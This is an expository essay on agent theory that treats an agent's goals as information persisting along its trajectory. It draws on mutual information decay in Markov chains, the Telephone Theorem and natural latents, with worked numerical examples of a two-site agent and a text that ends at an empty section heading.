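# Goals and Memory as Persistent Information in Agents' Behaviour

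## What does it mean for information to persist along a trajectory?

A goal is an outcome that an agent, whether a person, an animal or a machine, acts to bring about. Someone who starts planning in March for a party on the last Saturday of June will make tens of thousands of small movements before the guests arrive, and almost none of them leaves a trace by June. Nobody at the party could work out which hand held the phone during the call to the caterer. But the date and the guest list shape the phone calls in March, the invitations in April and the crowd in the garden in June, so an observer who saw only the party could reconstruct them, and one who learned them in March could predict much of the party.

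One hypothesis, which generalises from this case, is that an agent's goals are information that persists along its trajectory. When two stretches of an agent's behaviour are separated by a long time, most details of the earlier stretch don't help predict the later one, and the information that does help is mostly about the agent's goals.

johnswentworth (2022), in *Optimization at a Distance*, used party planning to illustrate the idea that agents steer things far away from themselves, with snapshots of the universe at successive moments as the layers in between. (The name is that of John Wentworth, who works on the theory of agents.) The essay *100 dinners and a workshop* builds on that example and comes closer to the hypothesis itself. It describes an automaton that follows a punched tape of instructions. The automaton builds a computer system, trains an artificial general intelligence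 on it, and types in whatever goal the tape specifies, in this case to beam a pattern of radio waves towards Pluto. Now suppose someone scrambles one segment of the tape before the automaton starts, and someone else listens near Pluto a hundred years later. If the scrambled segment held a construction step, the project usually fails, and the silence near Pluto gives almost no clue to which characters changed. If the segment was redundant, nothing changes. But if it held the radio pattern, the listener can recover the alteration in full, perhaps as a burst of static in the middle of some Mozart. The essay's term for this is "Goal-like Correlations".

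This thought experiment stipulates a machine that keeps broadcasting through storms and earthquakes, so the survival of the goal is an assumption. It still makes the hypothesis concrete enough to express mathematically. It also depends on the premise that the goal on the tape could have been different.

### Trajectories, policies and bits

A trajectory is the sequence of states, or of states and actions, that a system passes through. The planner's trajectory might list the planner's location and activity minute by minute. A window is a contiguous stretch of a trajectory, such as the second week of March, and the lag is the time between two observations or two windows. A policy is the rule that determines an agent's actions, or their probabilities, from its situation and goal. The situation can include a lot of history. In the formal model in *Embedded Agency* (2019), for example, each action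 is a function of every earlier action, observation and reward.

Information theory supplies the measure of how much one part of a trajectory reveals about another. The entropy of a variable X is the average uncertainty about its value, in bits:

H(X) = − Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

If the party could fall on any of four Saturdays with equal probability, the entropy of the date is 2 bits. Mutual information is the average number of bits of that uncertainty which knowledge of another variable Y removes:

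I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y) = Σ p(x, y) log₂ [ p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y)) ]

An email that always narrows the four Saturdays to two equally likely ones shares 1 bit with the date, and one that names the day shares all 2 bits. The planner's choice of shoes presumably shares none, since mutual information is zero exactly when the two variables are independent. Lin and Tegmark (2016) point out in *Criticality in Formal Languages and Statistical Physics* that mutual information also has a practical advantage over the ordinary correlation coefficient, which requires numbers that one can multiply and average. Mutual information works just as well for symbols, and so for actions like "phones the caterer".

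### Why information can only fall along a Markov chain

A Markov chain is a random process in which the next state depends only on the present state, so once you know the present state, knowing earlier ones doesn't improve your predictions. A board game played with dice is a Markov chain if the position on the board, including whose turn it is, determines the odds of every later position.

Let X₀ be the starting state, Xₛ a later one and Xₜ one later still. One can split the information that Xₛ and Xₜ jointly hold about the start in two ways:

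I(X₀; Xₛ) + I(X₀; Xₜ | Xₛ) = I(X₀; Xₜ) + I(X₀; Xₛ | Xₜ)

The second term on the left is zero, because in a Markov chain Xₜ adds nothing about the start to someone who already knows Xₛ. That leaves

I(X₀; Xₛ) − I(X₀; Xₜ) = I(X₀; Xₛ | Xₜ) ≥ 0

So, by the data-processing inequality, information about the start never increases from one step to the next. The right-hand side gives the exact amount lost, which is the information the earlier state adds about the start when the later state is already known.

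Suppose a chain has finitely many states, can get from every state to every other, and does not run in a fixed cycle. Wherever it starts, the probabilities of its states settle towards one long-run distribution, as a deck of cards approaches random order under repeated shuffling. The mixing time measures how quickly the chain loses information about its starting state. It is conventionally the number of steps needed, from any starting state, until no event's probability is more than 1/4 away from its long-run value.

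Lin and Tegmark prove that in such a chain the mutual information between two moments decays exponentially with the lag. Put the transition probabilities into a matrix M. Its largest eigenvalue is 1, which corresponds to the long-run distribution, and the second largest, λ₂, is smaller than 1 in absolute value. In the typical case, where all the eigenvalues differ, the probability of going from state a to state b in τ steps is

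(M^τ)_ba = μ_b + λ₂^τ A_ba

where μ_b is the long-run probability of b and A_ba is a correction that stays bounded. All memory of the starting state a sits in the correction, which shrinks by a factor λ₂ at each step. Mutual information depends on the square of the correction, because the corrections add up to zero over b and the terms of first order cancel. The result is an upper bound of the form C λ₂^(2τ), and at long lags the mutual information itself shrinks at the same rate, by a factor λ₂² per step. (The theorem calls log 1/|λ₂| the decay "timescale", but that quantity is large when the decay is fast, so it is really a rate.)

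The smallest example is a single bit that flips with probability 0.1 at each step. Here λ₂ is 0.8 and the mixing time is 4 steps. After one step, the bit shares 0.53 bits of information with its starting value, and soon each further step preserves only about 64% of the shared information that remains. If the flip probability is 0.001, λ₂ rises to 0.998 and the mixing time to 347 steps.

Hiding part of the system does not prevent the decay. Lin and Tegmark extend the theorem to hidden Markov models, in which an unseen internal state evolves as a Markov chain and emits observable signals. If the internal chain mixes, the information shared between signals also decays at least exponentially with the time between them. This applies even to an agent with private intentions, if the intentions and everything else about it form one finite mixing chain. A chain that splits into parts with no passage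 between them does not mix, and it can keep a constant amount of information forever because anyone who sees its current state knows which part it started in.

Mutual information falls more slowly over long distances in human text and music than in small mixing chains. Lin and Tegmark measured it against separation in English and French text, a Bach partita and a human chromosome, and found that it fell roughly as a power law, much more slowly at long range than any exponential. *Rethinking the Relationship between the Power Law and Hierarchical Structures* (2025) reports that a power law also fitted the decay for parts of speech clearly better than an exponential. This slow decay does not by itself show a writer's purpose, since it also appears in the chromosome. Much of the long-range information in Lin and Tegmark's data seemed to come from poems in the French sample and web markup in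 the Wikipedia sample.

Counting the remembered past as part of the present state turns any process with a long memory into a Markov chain, but the chain can be enormous. With four symbols and a memory of 1,000 steps, Lin and Tegmark calculate that it needs more than 10^602 parameters. The same method works for an agent whose policy draws on its whole history. If the state includes the agent's memory, its diary and its surroundings, the sequence of full states is a Markov chain. The transition matrix would be too large to write down, but the data-processing inequality still holds.

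### The Telephone Theorem

In the game of telephone, players whisper a message down a line and compare the last version with the first. Wentworth's Telephone Theorem treats any Markov chain as such a line. For a planner, each message is a time slice, the complete state of the planner and its surroundings at one moment.

*Natural Abstractions*, a long critique of Wentworth's research programme by Erik, Leon and Lawrence, gives a formal version. Let fₙ(Xₙ) be the probability distribution over X₀ that someone who knows Xₙ should hold, which is the best available summary of what slice n reveals about the starting state. The paper proves that this summary converges to a limit as n grows. Mutual information with the start can only fall and cannot go below zero, so if it is finite to begin with, it must approach a limit. Near that limit, the remaining losses are tiny. By the identity above, a tiny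 loss between two slices means that the earlier one would add almost nothing about the start for someone who knew the later one. The two slices therefore support nearly the same conclusions about X₀, and the summary hardly changes from then on.

Wentworth writes in *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis* that information in the long run is "either perfectly conserved or completely lost", and that only quantities that stay exactly equal from one part of the system to the next can conserve it. The intuition came from chaotic physical systems. In a sealed box of gas, collisions amplify small uncertainties about the molecules until their early positions are useless for prediction, while the total energy and the number of molecules stay the same. Physicists have long described gases in equilibrium by such conserved quantities. When the theorem is applied across time, the party's date corresponds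 to the energy, and the hand on the phone corresponds to a molecule's position.

The gloss is stronger than the theorem. *Overview of John's writing on natural abstractions*, the appendix to the critique, notes that the summaries of neighbouring slices may differ at every step and still converge. In Wentworth's example, someone cuts two new pieces of string to match the length of a first, with a small independent error in each, and throws the original away. They then do the same with each copy, and so on. No piece exactly matches the one it was copied from, but the average length in each generation stays close to the average in the one before, and increasingly so as the copies multiply. Even after infinitely many generations, the average gives a usable estimate of the first string's length. A party date is similarly protected when it is in the planner's diary, the caterer's order book and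 forty guests' phones, because losing any one copy does little harm.

The appendix also explains that what survives need not be small or simple, contrary to a common reading of the theorem. The theorem sets no limit on the size of the summary, and it applies equally to chains that lose no information. Wentworth has since accepted that exact constraints need not be low-dimensional. This is a serious gap when the theorem is applied to agents. If the microscopic state of the world evolved by exact and reversible laws, each slice would determine every earlier one, including the hand on the phone, and the theorem would hold without singling anything out. The contrast between goals and details appears only after someone chooses a coarser description or adds noise to the dynamics, so that the details are lost.

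One reader's comment raised a further objection, that the theorem is close to a tautology. On this view, the summary is sufficient by construction, because it is defined as everything that slice n reveals about the start, and the rest amounts to the fact that a quantity that cannot go below zero cannot keep falling by the same amount. The same reader granted that the proof was not trivial. Wentworth defends the theorem's value on computational grounds, because finding conserved quantities means solving equations, which is far easier than summing over every possible state of a large system. Erik and colleagues doubt that the theorem shows as much as this suggests. For the question of goals, the objection seems to me to stand, because nothing in the theorem picks out the date rather than the colour of the napkins.

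 The objection, in other words, largely stands.

The same reader noted that the summary may approach its limit without ever reaching it, and that the original argument did not treat this case precisely. The formal proof by Erik and colleagues establishes convergence in this case but not its speed, so a chain could take a day or a billion years to come near its limit. For finite mixing chains, λ₂ gives the speed, but the limit is zero, so no information survives.

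Another objection is that the theorem runs in the wrong direction. It describes what increasingly distant slices reveal about one fixed target, X₀, whereas the hypothesis about goals requires a summary of today that predicts many different later moments. A short argument, not Wentworth's, partly answers this objection for a single timeline. In a Markov chain, today influences June only through April, so any summary of today that is sufficient for predicting the full state in April is also sufficient for June. The same summary therefore works for every later date. The argument does not show that the summary is small, and it does not cover distant things that lie off the timeline.

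Another commenter pointed out that people lose information and get it back. Someone who mishears a date can ask again a week later, and someone who forgets an idea may have it a second time. If the slices are complete, this is consistent with the theorem, because the date was still in the other person's memory and the facts that prompted the idea were still in the world. But for anyone who watches only the agent, the information visible in its behaviour can fall to nothing and then return. For example, the planner may do nothing about the party throughout April and take it up again in May.

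### A gap between timescales

The hypothesis fails if the infinite limit is taken literally. The planner may move the party to July when the venue floods, misremember the guest list, or give up the idea. If every step carries some fixed chance, however small, that a new goal replaces the old one regardless of what it was, information about the original goal goes to zero like everything else. Erik and colleagues make the general point with a rotating gear, whose speed matters to someone standing a few feet away but not in another galaxy or at the heat death of the universe. They argue that the abstractions people care about belong to finite distances and times, and Wentworth agreed. The appendix to Erik and colleagues' critique suggests looking for plateaus, stretches over which the information stays nearly level before it falls again.

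For goals, the useful claim is that an agent's aim changes much more slowly than the details of its movements. We can calculate this by extending the earlier example of two flipping bits. Suppose a thousand details each flip with probability 0.1 per step, and one more bit, the goal, flips with probability 0.001. If all the bits are independent, the total information that persists is the sum of what persists in each bit.

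| Lag (steps) | Information from the 1,000 details (bits) | Information from the goal (bits) | Goal's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 531 | 0.989 | 0.2% |
| 5 | 78.9 | 0.955 | 1.2% |
| 20 | 0.096 | 0.861 | 90% |
| 200 | below 10⁻³⁰ | 0.354 | practically 100% |
| 1,000 | below 10⁻³⁰ | 0.013 | practically 100% |

At a lag of one step, the details obscure the goal. By 20 steps, the goal accounts for nine tenths of the remaining information, although some information about the goal has also been lost. At 1,000 steps, practically all the surviving information concerns the goal, but so little remains that an observer would need a great many trajectories to detect it. The hypothesis is most likely to hold at intermediate lags, well above the mixing time of the details and well below the time over which the goal changes. For the party, that probably means weeks. Over a few seconds, the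 planner's posture outweighs everything else, and by the following spring the planner may have moved on to another party.

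## How does a lasting goal change the way information decays?

Real goals affect the details of behaviour, unlike the goal bit in the last example, which had no effect on the thousand details around it. Someone planning a garden party phones different people in March and visits different shops in June than someone planning a formal dinner. Each stretch of behaviour therefore carries evidence of the goal, so two stretches share information about it however far apart they are.

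To put this mathematically, let the goal variable G be the agent's objective, treated as a random variable that can take several values. Chance picks its value at the start of each run, and the agent keeps it to the end. Suppose also that, given the goal, the agent's behaviour is a mixing chain, so that it soon forgets the details of what it was doing. Mutual information between two observations then falls as the lag grows, but it stops falling at a level above zero. That level is a plateau. (It needs a goal that varies between runs, because a variable with only one value has no entropy for the observations to share.)

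### Why the fall stops

Let X be an early observation and Y a late one. The information that X holds about Y and G together splits in two ways, by the same rule that gave the data-processing inequality:

I(X; Y) + I(X; G | Y) = I(X; G) + I(X; Y | G)

Rearranging gives

I(X; Y) = [ I(X; G) − I(X; G | Y) ] + I(X; Y | G)

The final term, I(X; Y | G), is the information the two observations share once the goal is known. It consists of passing details, such as where the agent happened to be standing, and it shrinks exponentially with the lag. The bracket is the information X provides about the goal, minus what X would still provide once Y is known. At long lags, the bracket is the evidence about the goal that X and Y have in common, and it no longer depends on the lag.

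The height of the plateau depends on how differently the agent behaves under different goals. Write μ_g(x) for the long-run share of time that an agent with goal g spends in state x, and μ(x) for the average of those shares over all goals. At long lags, the probability of seeing x early and y late differs from what independence would give by

Σ p(g) [μ_g(x) − μ(x)] [μ_g(y) − μ(y)]

When x and y are the same state, this sum is a variance. It is zero for every state only if all goals lead to the same long-run shares, in which case there is no plateau. For example, a planner who secretly hopes to impress a neighbour is indistinguishable from one who doesn't if both do the same things equally often. The plateau can never exceed H(G), the entropy of the goal.

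*Quantifying Emergence in terms of Persistent Mutual Information* (Ball, Diakonova and MacKay, 2010) gives a closely related result that does not mention goals. Persistent mutual information is the information that a system's past shares with its future after a gap in time. Suppose the system settles into one of several regions, with probability pᵢ for region i, and almost never moves between them. As the gap grows to infinity, the information that remains is −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, the entropy of the choice of region. Lin and Tegmark derive the same constant for Markov chains that split into separate parts. An agent with a lasting goal fits both descriptions, because its full state includes the goal and the goal never changes during a run.

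Ball and colleagues had physical systems in mind. A magnet that orders as it cools settles into one of several directions of magnetisation and keeps it, so early and late measurements of the same magnet agree even though the magnet has no goal. The plateau is therefore evidence of some lasting difference between runs, but further evidence is needed to show that the runs differ in their goals.

A steady rhythm can produce a plateau too. If a system repeats a cycle of T steps, and the observer starts watching at a random point in the cycle, the phase supplies log₂ T bits at every lag. For example, if a night watchman visits four stations in perfect time, his current station gives 2 bits of information about where he will be at any later step, regardless of his goal. Ball and colleagues measured this effect in the logistic map, a one-line equation whose output repeatedly doubles its period as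 a parameter increases. The persistent information rose by one bit at each doubling. *The Elusive Present* (2015) objects that information at infinite lag responds only to this restricted kind of structure, and so cannot serve as the general measure of emergent organisation that Ball and colleagues had proposed. For agents, the remedy is to remember that the plateau equals goal information only when behaviour mixes once the goal is known. The watchman's behaviour does not, though small irregularities in his timing would eventually erase the phase.

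### An agent with two sites

In a simple example, an agent is equally likely to prefer site A or site B. At each step it leaves its preferred site with probability 0.05 and returns from the other site with probability 0.45, so it spends 90% of its time at the preferred site. The second eigenvalue of this chain is 1 − 0.05 − 0.45 = 0.5, so for a given goal, the correlation between two positions halves with each additional step between them.

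An observer who sees only the agent's position will find it at different sites, τ steps apart, with probability

d = 0.18 (1 − 0.5^τ)

where 0.18 is twice 0.9 × 0.1. Both sites are equally likely overall, so the mutual information is

I = 1 + d log₂ d + (1 − d) log₂ (1 − d)

The table compares this with what someone who already knew the goal would find, and with a variant in which the goal flips between A and B with probability 0.01 per step. All figures are in bits.

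| Lag (steps) | Goal lasts the whole run | Goal already known to the observer | Goal flips with probability 0.01 per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.56 | 0.11 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 0.43 | 0.03 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.0007 | 0.27 |
| 10 | 0.32 | below 10⁻⁶ | 0.21 |
| 20 | 0.32 | below 10⁻¹² | 0.14 |
| 100 | 0.32 | practically 0 | 0.005 |

With a lasting goal, the information drops for a few steps and then stays at 0.32 bits indefinitely. Almost all of the drop is over by lag 5, when the information is still about 0.012 bits above the plateau, much more than the 0.0007 bits that the positions share once the goal is known. This excess only halves with each step because the first-order corrections that cancel in a single mixing chain do not cancel in a mixture of two.

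If the goal can flip, the whole system mixes again, and the shared information keeps falling instead of levelling off. By lag 100, which is the average wait between flips, the two positions share only 0.005 bits. Runs with an odd number of flips are by then nearly as common as runs with an even number, so the agent has its original goal with probability 0.57. The goals at the two times therefore share just 0.013 bits, and noise in the positions reduces this to 0.005. Intermediate lags are again the most useful. At 10 steps, the details have gone but 0.21 bits remain.

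### Longer windows come closer to the full entropy

The goal in the two-site example has an entropy of 1 bit, yet distant positions share only 0.32 bits, because the agent is at the wrong site a tenth of the time and each observation may mislead. Whole windows do better. Let X and Y now stand for two windows with a gap between them. The identity above leads to a pair of bounds:

H(G) − H(G | X) − H(G | Y) ≤ I(X; Y) ≤ H(G) + I(X; Y | G)

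The lower bound falls short of H(G), the entropy of the goal, by the uncertainty about the goal that remains after observing each window alone. The upper bound exceeds H(G) by the information in any other details that persist across the gap. If different goals produce distinguishable behaviour, long windows reduce the uncertainty and a long gap removes the details, so the information shared between the windows approaches H(G).

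In the example, suppose an observer notes the agent's position nine times in each window, ten steps apart, and takes a majority vote. At that spacing, the nine observations are almost independent given the goal. Each vote picks the wrong site with probability 0.0009. Votes from two distant windows disagree with probability 0.0018 and share 0.98 bits of information.

Nine consecutive positions would be less useful, because the agent usually stays where it is. The first position supplies 0.53 bits about the goal and the next adds only 0.08. The total can't exceed 1 bit, however long the record, because that is all there is to know about which site the agent prefers. Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues (2025), in *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning*, study the same structure in text, where passages come from different sources, such as one about Harry Potter and another about Willy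 Wonka. A model's next-word predictions improve as a passage goes on, partly because the context reveals which source the passage came from. The researchers trained neural networks on simple artificial sequences and found that the networks' errors converged to the theoretical curve.

*Properties of Persistent Mutual Information and Emergence* (Gmeiner, 2012) defines persistent mutual information by letting both the windows and the gap between them grow without limit. It proves that this quantity cannot exceed the excess entropy, which is the mutual information between the entire past and the entire future with no gap. For the two-site agent, the excess entropy is 1.11 bits. The extra 0.11 bits arise because the agent is probably where it was a step before. They vanish once the gap is a few steps long, leaving the 1 bit about the goal.

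### Forgetting the start

Goals are also associated with a loss of information. Samengo (2017) argues in *The role of the observer in goal-directed behavior* that in such behaviour many different starting states lead to the same outcome, so the outcome does not reveal the start. For example, a football may start anywhere in the stadium and end up in the net. Samengo treats the resulting fall in entropy as the defining feature of goal-directed behaviour. Journeys that end at the same car park from arbitrary starting points, in varying traffic, are evidence that a car drives itself, whereas a single journey is not.

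This account is consistent with the idea that goals are persistent information, because the two concern different variables. Suppose an experimenter places the two-site agent at a random site, without regard to its goal. Five steps later, the agent's position shares only about 0.0007 bits with its starting position. Yet its positions at steps 5 and 10 share 0.31 bits, nearly the full plateau, because both depend on the goal, which persists.

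In this example, the two accounts give the same number, 0.53 bits. When the agent lands, its position has 1 bit of entropy. A few steps later, someone who knows the goal has only 0.47 bits of uncertainty about where the agent is. The reduction of 0.53 bits equals the information that one position gives about the goal, because both are H(X) − H(X | G). This agreement depends on a symmetry of the example, since positions averaged over both goals are as spread out as the random starts were.

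As far as anyone knows, the laws of physics are reversible, so information about a system's starting state can't disappear. Samengo proposes that it moves into variables the observer doesn't track. An example is Maxwell's demon, an imaginary creature that operates a door between two chambers of gas and lets molecules pass only from right to left. The gas ends up in the left chamber however it started, and an observer who watched only the gas could describe it as having the goal of shrinking. But the demon's memory holds a record of where each molecule came from. If the observer counts that memory as part of the system, the entropy stays constant and the apparent goal disappears. On this view, whether a system has a goal depends partly on where the observer draws its boundary. The plateau also depends partly on the observer, because it stands out only in a description coarse enough to lose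 the details.

Samengo goes further, holding that any system whose entropy falls in this way has a goal, in that an observer can ascribe one to it. This seems too broad, and the plateau helps to show why. A marble that rolls to the bottom of a bowl loses information about its starting point as thoroughly as any agent does, but it can end up in only one place, so its resting place carries no information that would distinguish one goal from another.

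Flint's essay *The ground of optimization* treats such cases more carefully. It defines an optimizing system as one that tends to evolve from a broad set of starting configurations, its basin of attraction, towards a much smaller set of target configurations, even when disturbed along the way. A team of builders with a blueprint is an example. If someone removes a few walls during the night, the team replaces them the next day. An observer can learn almost nothing from the finished house about where the bricks lay at the start or about the missing walls, but a great deal about the blueprint.

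The two-site agent is a simple example of this robustness. If someone moves it from its preferred site to the other one, its chance of being at the preferred site five steps later is 87%, compared with 90% if nobody had moved it. The difference halves with each step, the same rate at which every other detail decays.

A ball in a valley also satisfies Flint's definition. But Flint also grades systems by retargetability, which is whether a microscopic change could make them optimize for a different target. Changing a few memory registers in a robot that moves a vase would make it deliver the vase somewhere else, whereas no microscopic change would make the ball roll to another spot. A tree is in between, because changing the shape of its leaves would require altering the genes in all its cells at once. The plateau requires something close to retargetability. The values of G correspond to the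 targets that such a change could install, and the robustness ensures that each target shows up in behaviour regardless of the starting state.

Information can also persist in a landscape with two valleys. A ball dropped at random on the ridge rolls into one valley and stays there, so its early and late positions share a lasting bit. This bit is about the start, because where the ball landed determined which valley it entered. Ball and colleagues allow for this case, and note that in deterministic systems the probability of each region depends entirely on how one samples the starting points. An experimenter can distinguish the ball from the two-site agent by dropping each at random, because the drop site predicts the ball's final valley but not the agent's preferred site.

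### The goal as a natural latent

A latent variable is an unobserved quantity that a model uses to explain observations, such as the temperature of a gas in a model of its molecules. Two observers can make the same predictions but explain them with different latent variables. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) gives two conditions under which they can be sure of translating between their explanations. The conditions apply to a latent Λ and two observed parts of the world, X and Y.

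Mediation requires X and Y to be independent given Λ. Redundancy requires that Λ can be determined from X alone and from Y alone. A latent that satisfies both conditions is a natural latent. Temperature is an example for two well-separated chunks of a gas in equilibrium, since it can be measured from either chunk, and once it is known, the molecules in one chunk give no further information about those in the other. Both conditions can hold approximately. The error in mediation is I(X; Y | Λ), and the error in redundancy is the larger of H(Λ | X) and H(Λ | Y), both measured in bits.

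With the goal as Λ and two windows of behaviour as X and Y, these are the same quantities that separate I(X; Y) from H(G) in the bounds above. So a lasting goal is approximately a natural latent under the same conditions that bring the mutual information between windows close to the entropy of the goal. For the two-site agent, windows of any length separated by ten steps have a mediation error below 10⁻⁶ bits, because once the goal is known, the windows depend on each other only through the last position in the early window and the first in the late one. Redundancy is harder to achieve. A single position leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the goal, so the goal is not a natural latent over single positions. The nine-observation vote reduces this uncertainty to 0.01 bits.

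Wentworth and Lorell recommend the same use of windows for 1,000 rolls of a die with an unknown bias. They advise splitting the rolls into two sets of 500 instead of treating each roll as a separate observation, because their error bounds grow with the number of parts. They also informally describe Markov chains with separated timescales. If part of the state almost certainly survives T steps and the rest is forgotten in that time, the surviving part should be an approximate natural latent between the first state and the last. The two-site agent is a numerical example of this.

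The main theorem is that if one latent satisfies mediation and another satisfies redundancy, then the mediating latent determines the redundant one, with an error of at most the mediation error plus twice the redundancy error. The mediating latent must therefore contain any information that can be recovered from each part alone. The post *stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms* restates this in terms of mutual information, with the mediator holding essentially all the information the two parts share.

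Suppose a neuroscientist explains the resemblance between an animal's early and late behaviour by a lasting pattern of neural activity, without mentioning goals. If that pattern fully accounts for the resemblance, and the animal behaves like the two-site agent, someone who knew the pattern would have at most about 0.02 bits of uncertainty about the preferred site. The pattern must therefore contain the goal, though it may contain much more. However, the theorem cannot show that "goal" is the right word for this information, because "the site where this animal is tethered" would pass the same tests.

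Goals can also differ by degrees, as coin biases do in another of Wentworth and Lorell's calculations. Someone flips a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000 and records whether heads or tails came up more often in each. If every bias from 0 to 1 is equally likely, the second batch leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the first. Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from coins within about 0.03 of fair. An agent with a slight preference for one site would be similarly hard to classify, and its goal would satisfy redundancy only over much longer windows.

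Redundancy also fails if the goal does not affect behaviour in one of the windows, as when the party planner does nothing about the party all April. Mediation fails if anything else lasts as long as the goal and affects behaviour in both windows. For example, a person's dominant hand, home address and way of walking persist when their goals change. For a real agent, the plateau between long windows combines the effects of all of these with those of the goal, which may be a small part of the total.

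### Slower than exponential, without a plateau

Information can also decay as a power law, a third pattern between an exponential fall to zero and a permanent plateau. In a power law, each doubling of the distance multiplies the information by a constant factor. Lin and Tegmark prove that no finite Markov chain can produce this pattern and show that a simple branching process can.

Their process grows a text from a single symbol. At each stage, every symbol gives way to q new ones, each chosen at random with probabilities that depend on the symbol it replaces. After u stages the text has q^u symbols. Two symbols that lie τ places apart typically have their most recent common ancestor about log_q τ stages back, so the path between them, up to the ancestor and down again, has about 2 log_q τ links. Information decays exponentially along that path. But the length of the path grows only with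 the logarithm of the distance, and an exponential of a logarithm is a power:

I ∝ τ^(−k), with k = 4 log_q (1/|λ₂|)

where λ₂ is the second eigenvalue of the matrix that gives the probabilities for each replacement. Lin and Tegmark simulated a case with two symbols, q = 2, and a 0.9 probability that each new symbol copies its parent. The results matched the formula. Here λ₂ is 0.8, as it was for the single bit that flips with probability 0.1, and the contrast between the two is enormous. The branching text keeps about 41% of its information from one doubling of the distance to the next. Over ten doublings, from a separation of 1 to 1,024, the text retains about one part in 7,500, while the flipping bit retains less than one part in 10¹⁹⁰.

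The branching process has no lasting goal in the sense of this section, because even the first symbol's influence fades as the text grows. But it has choices at many levels, each governing a longer stretch of text than the choices below it. An agent with several layers of aims might leave a similar pattern in its behaviour. A plateau, by contrast, requires a single choice that governs the whole run.

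Measuring the information shared between single symbols can also miss information shared between larger blocks. In *L²M*, Chen, Mayné i Comas and colleagues (2025) construct two families of probability distributions in which the information between single symbols decays identically with distance. The information between neighbouring blocks, however, grows as a power of the block length in one family and only logarithmically in the other. They therefore call it misleading to infer the long-range structure of language from the kind of curve that Lin and Tegmark measured. Using large language models to estimate the probabilities of text from old books and Wikipedia, they found that the information shared between the two halves of a passage kept growing as a power of its length over thousands of tokens (the words and word fragments that such models process).

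The two-site agent could never do this, because the two halves of its record share at most 1.11 bits, however long the record is. A goal with only a few possible values puts a low limit on how much information distant stretches of behaviour can share, and text evidently isn't subject to such a low limit. A more detailed goal raises the limit. If each of forty guests independently had an equal chance of being on or off the planner's list, the list alone would have 40 bits of entropy, and two windows would share more information as they lengthened, until each had revealed the whole list.

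## Why does a fixed goal carry no measurable information?

The guest list had 40 bits of entropy only because each guest could have been on or off it. If the planner invites the same people to every party, the list shapes the planning just as much, but its entropy is zero. An observer who knows that the list never varies can't learn anything about it from the invitations.

A fixed goal carries no measurable information because the mutual information between a constant and anything else is zero. When one goal g has probability 1, the joint probability p(x, g) of a behaviour and the goal equals p(x) p(g), so every logarithm in the formula for mutual information is log 1, and the sum is zero. *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* (Grünwald and Vitányi, 2008) connects this property to the engineering problem that Claude Shannon set out to solve in 1948. Engineers must design a communication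 system before they know which messages people will send, so it has to work for all of them. Shannon's quantities therefore depend on the set of possible messages and their probabilities, not on the content of any particular message. A source that can send only two messages has an entropy of at most 1 bit, even if each message is an encyclopedia.

So a goal must stay the same within a run for information about it to persist, and it must vary between runs for there to be any information to measure. If the agent with two sites has goal A in every run, for example, its positions share only as much information as they did for an observer who already knew the goal, which is practically none after ten steps. The plateau disappears, although the agent is exactly as purposeful as before.

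| Runs with goal A | Entropy of the goal (bits) | Plateau between two single positions (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0.32 |
| 90% | 0.47 | 0.09 |
| 99% | 0.08 | 0.003 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 |

If 99% of runs have goal A and the rest have goal B, no measurement can provide more than 0.08 bits about the goal on average, however long or precise it is. An observer who recognises a run with goal B gains 6.6 bits, but such runs are too rare to raise the average much.

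### Where the variation comes from

A goal ensemble is the set of runs, agents or hypothetical cases over which the goal varies, with a probability for each goal. Different ways of assembling one support different conclusions.

The most obvious remedy is to record many agents with different goals. A plateau then shows that the agents differ in some lasting way, though not necessarily in their goals, since even flies have lasting individual differences. Recording many runs of one agent helps, because the peculiarities of its body are then constant and, like a fixed goal, add no measurable information. But agents still choose goals to suit their circumstances. If a planner holds garden parties in summer and formal dinners in winter, the weather could produce much of the plateau.

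An experimenter can break this link by replacing the goal. If a coin toss decides which of two goals a robot receives, and nothing else changes, any systematic difference in its later behaviour is an effect of the replacement. The thought experiment with the instruction tape has this form. Such an experiment provides the strongest of the five kinds of evidence discussed here, but it requires an agent whose goal someone can replace without altering anything else. It also doesn't measure how often such agents have either goal in ordinary life, because the coin toss sets the probability of each goal.

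One long run can replace an ensemble of runs only if the goal changes along the way. Dębowski (2017), in *Is Natural Language a Perigraphic Process?*, illustrates this with texts. He imagines picking a random book from a library and counting keywords such as "bijection" and "fossil". The counts reveal the topic, which varies across the library but stays the same throughout the book, much as a lasting goal does in a run. If all the probabilities are instead estimated from the frequencies in a single endless text, a standard theorem implies that the estimated process almost surely has no random topic. Likewise, mutual information estimated from one endless run with goal A will show no plateau, even if half of all other runs have goal B.

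If the goal flips with probability 0.01 per step, the endless run contains both goals equally often, and its frequencies give the right answer. They show how long one goal typically lasts before another replaces it, but only if the same rule governs the changes throughout. Joining separate runs end to end still requires a choice of ensemble. Dębowski notes that when people assemble a long text from many books, their criteria for choosing the books determine whether the text has a persistent random topic.

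The fifth source of variation is an observer's uncertainty, which doesn't require the goal itself to vary. A neighbour who can't tell which of four equally likely parties the planner has in mind has 2 bits of uncertainty, even if the planner has only ever considered one. The planner's spouse, who knows the plan, has none. The same phone calls can therefore carry 2 bits for the neighbour and none for the spouse, and both figures are correct. The neighbour's figure measures how much there is to learn from watching the planner. Calculating it requires a model of what the planner would have done with each of the other goals, and the result is only as accurate as that model.

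The figure always depends on the probabilities. If each of the forty guests has a 90% chance of an invitation instead of 50%, the entropy of the list falls from 40 bits to about 19, although the planner works through a given list in the same way. One remedy is to report the channel capacity, the largest value that any choice of probabilities can produce. A single position of the two-site agent can provide at most 0.53 bits about its goal, and does so when the goals are equally likely. The channel capacity measures how well behaviour distinguishes the goals, regardless of how common they are, but it still depends on which goals someone chooses to include.

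When an agent's goal is fixed and its environment varies, its policy can carry information about the environment but none about the goal, even though the goal guides everything the agent does. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) considers an agent that always maximises the same reward but could be in any of many environments. Its optimal policy contains n log m bits about the environment, where n is the number of states and m is the number of actions available in each. With ten states and four actions, that is 20 bits.

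### Goal revelation and its bounds

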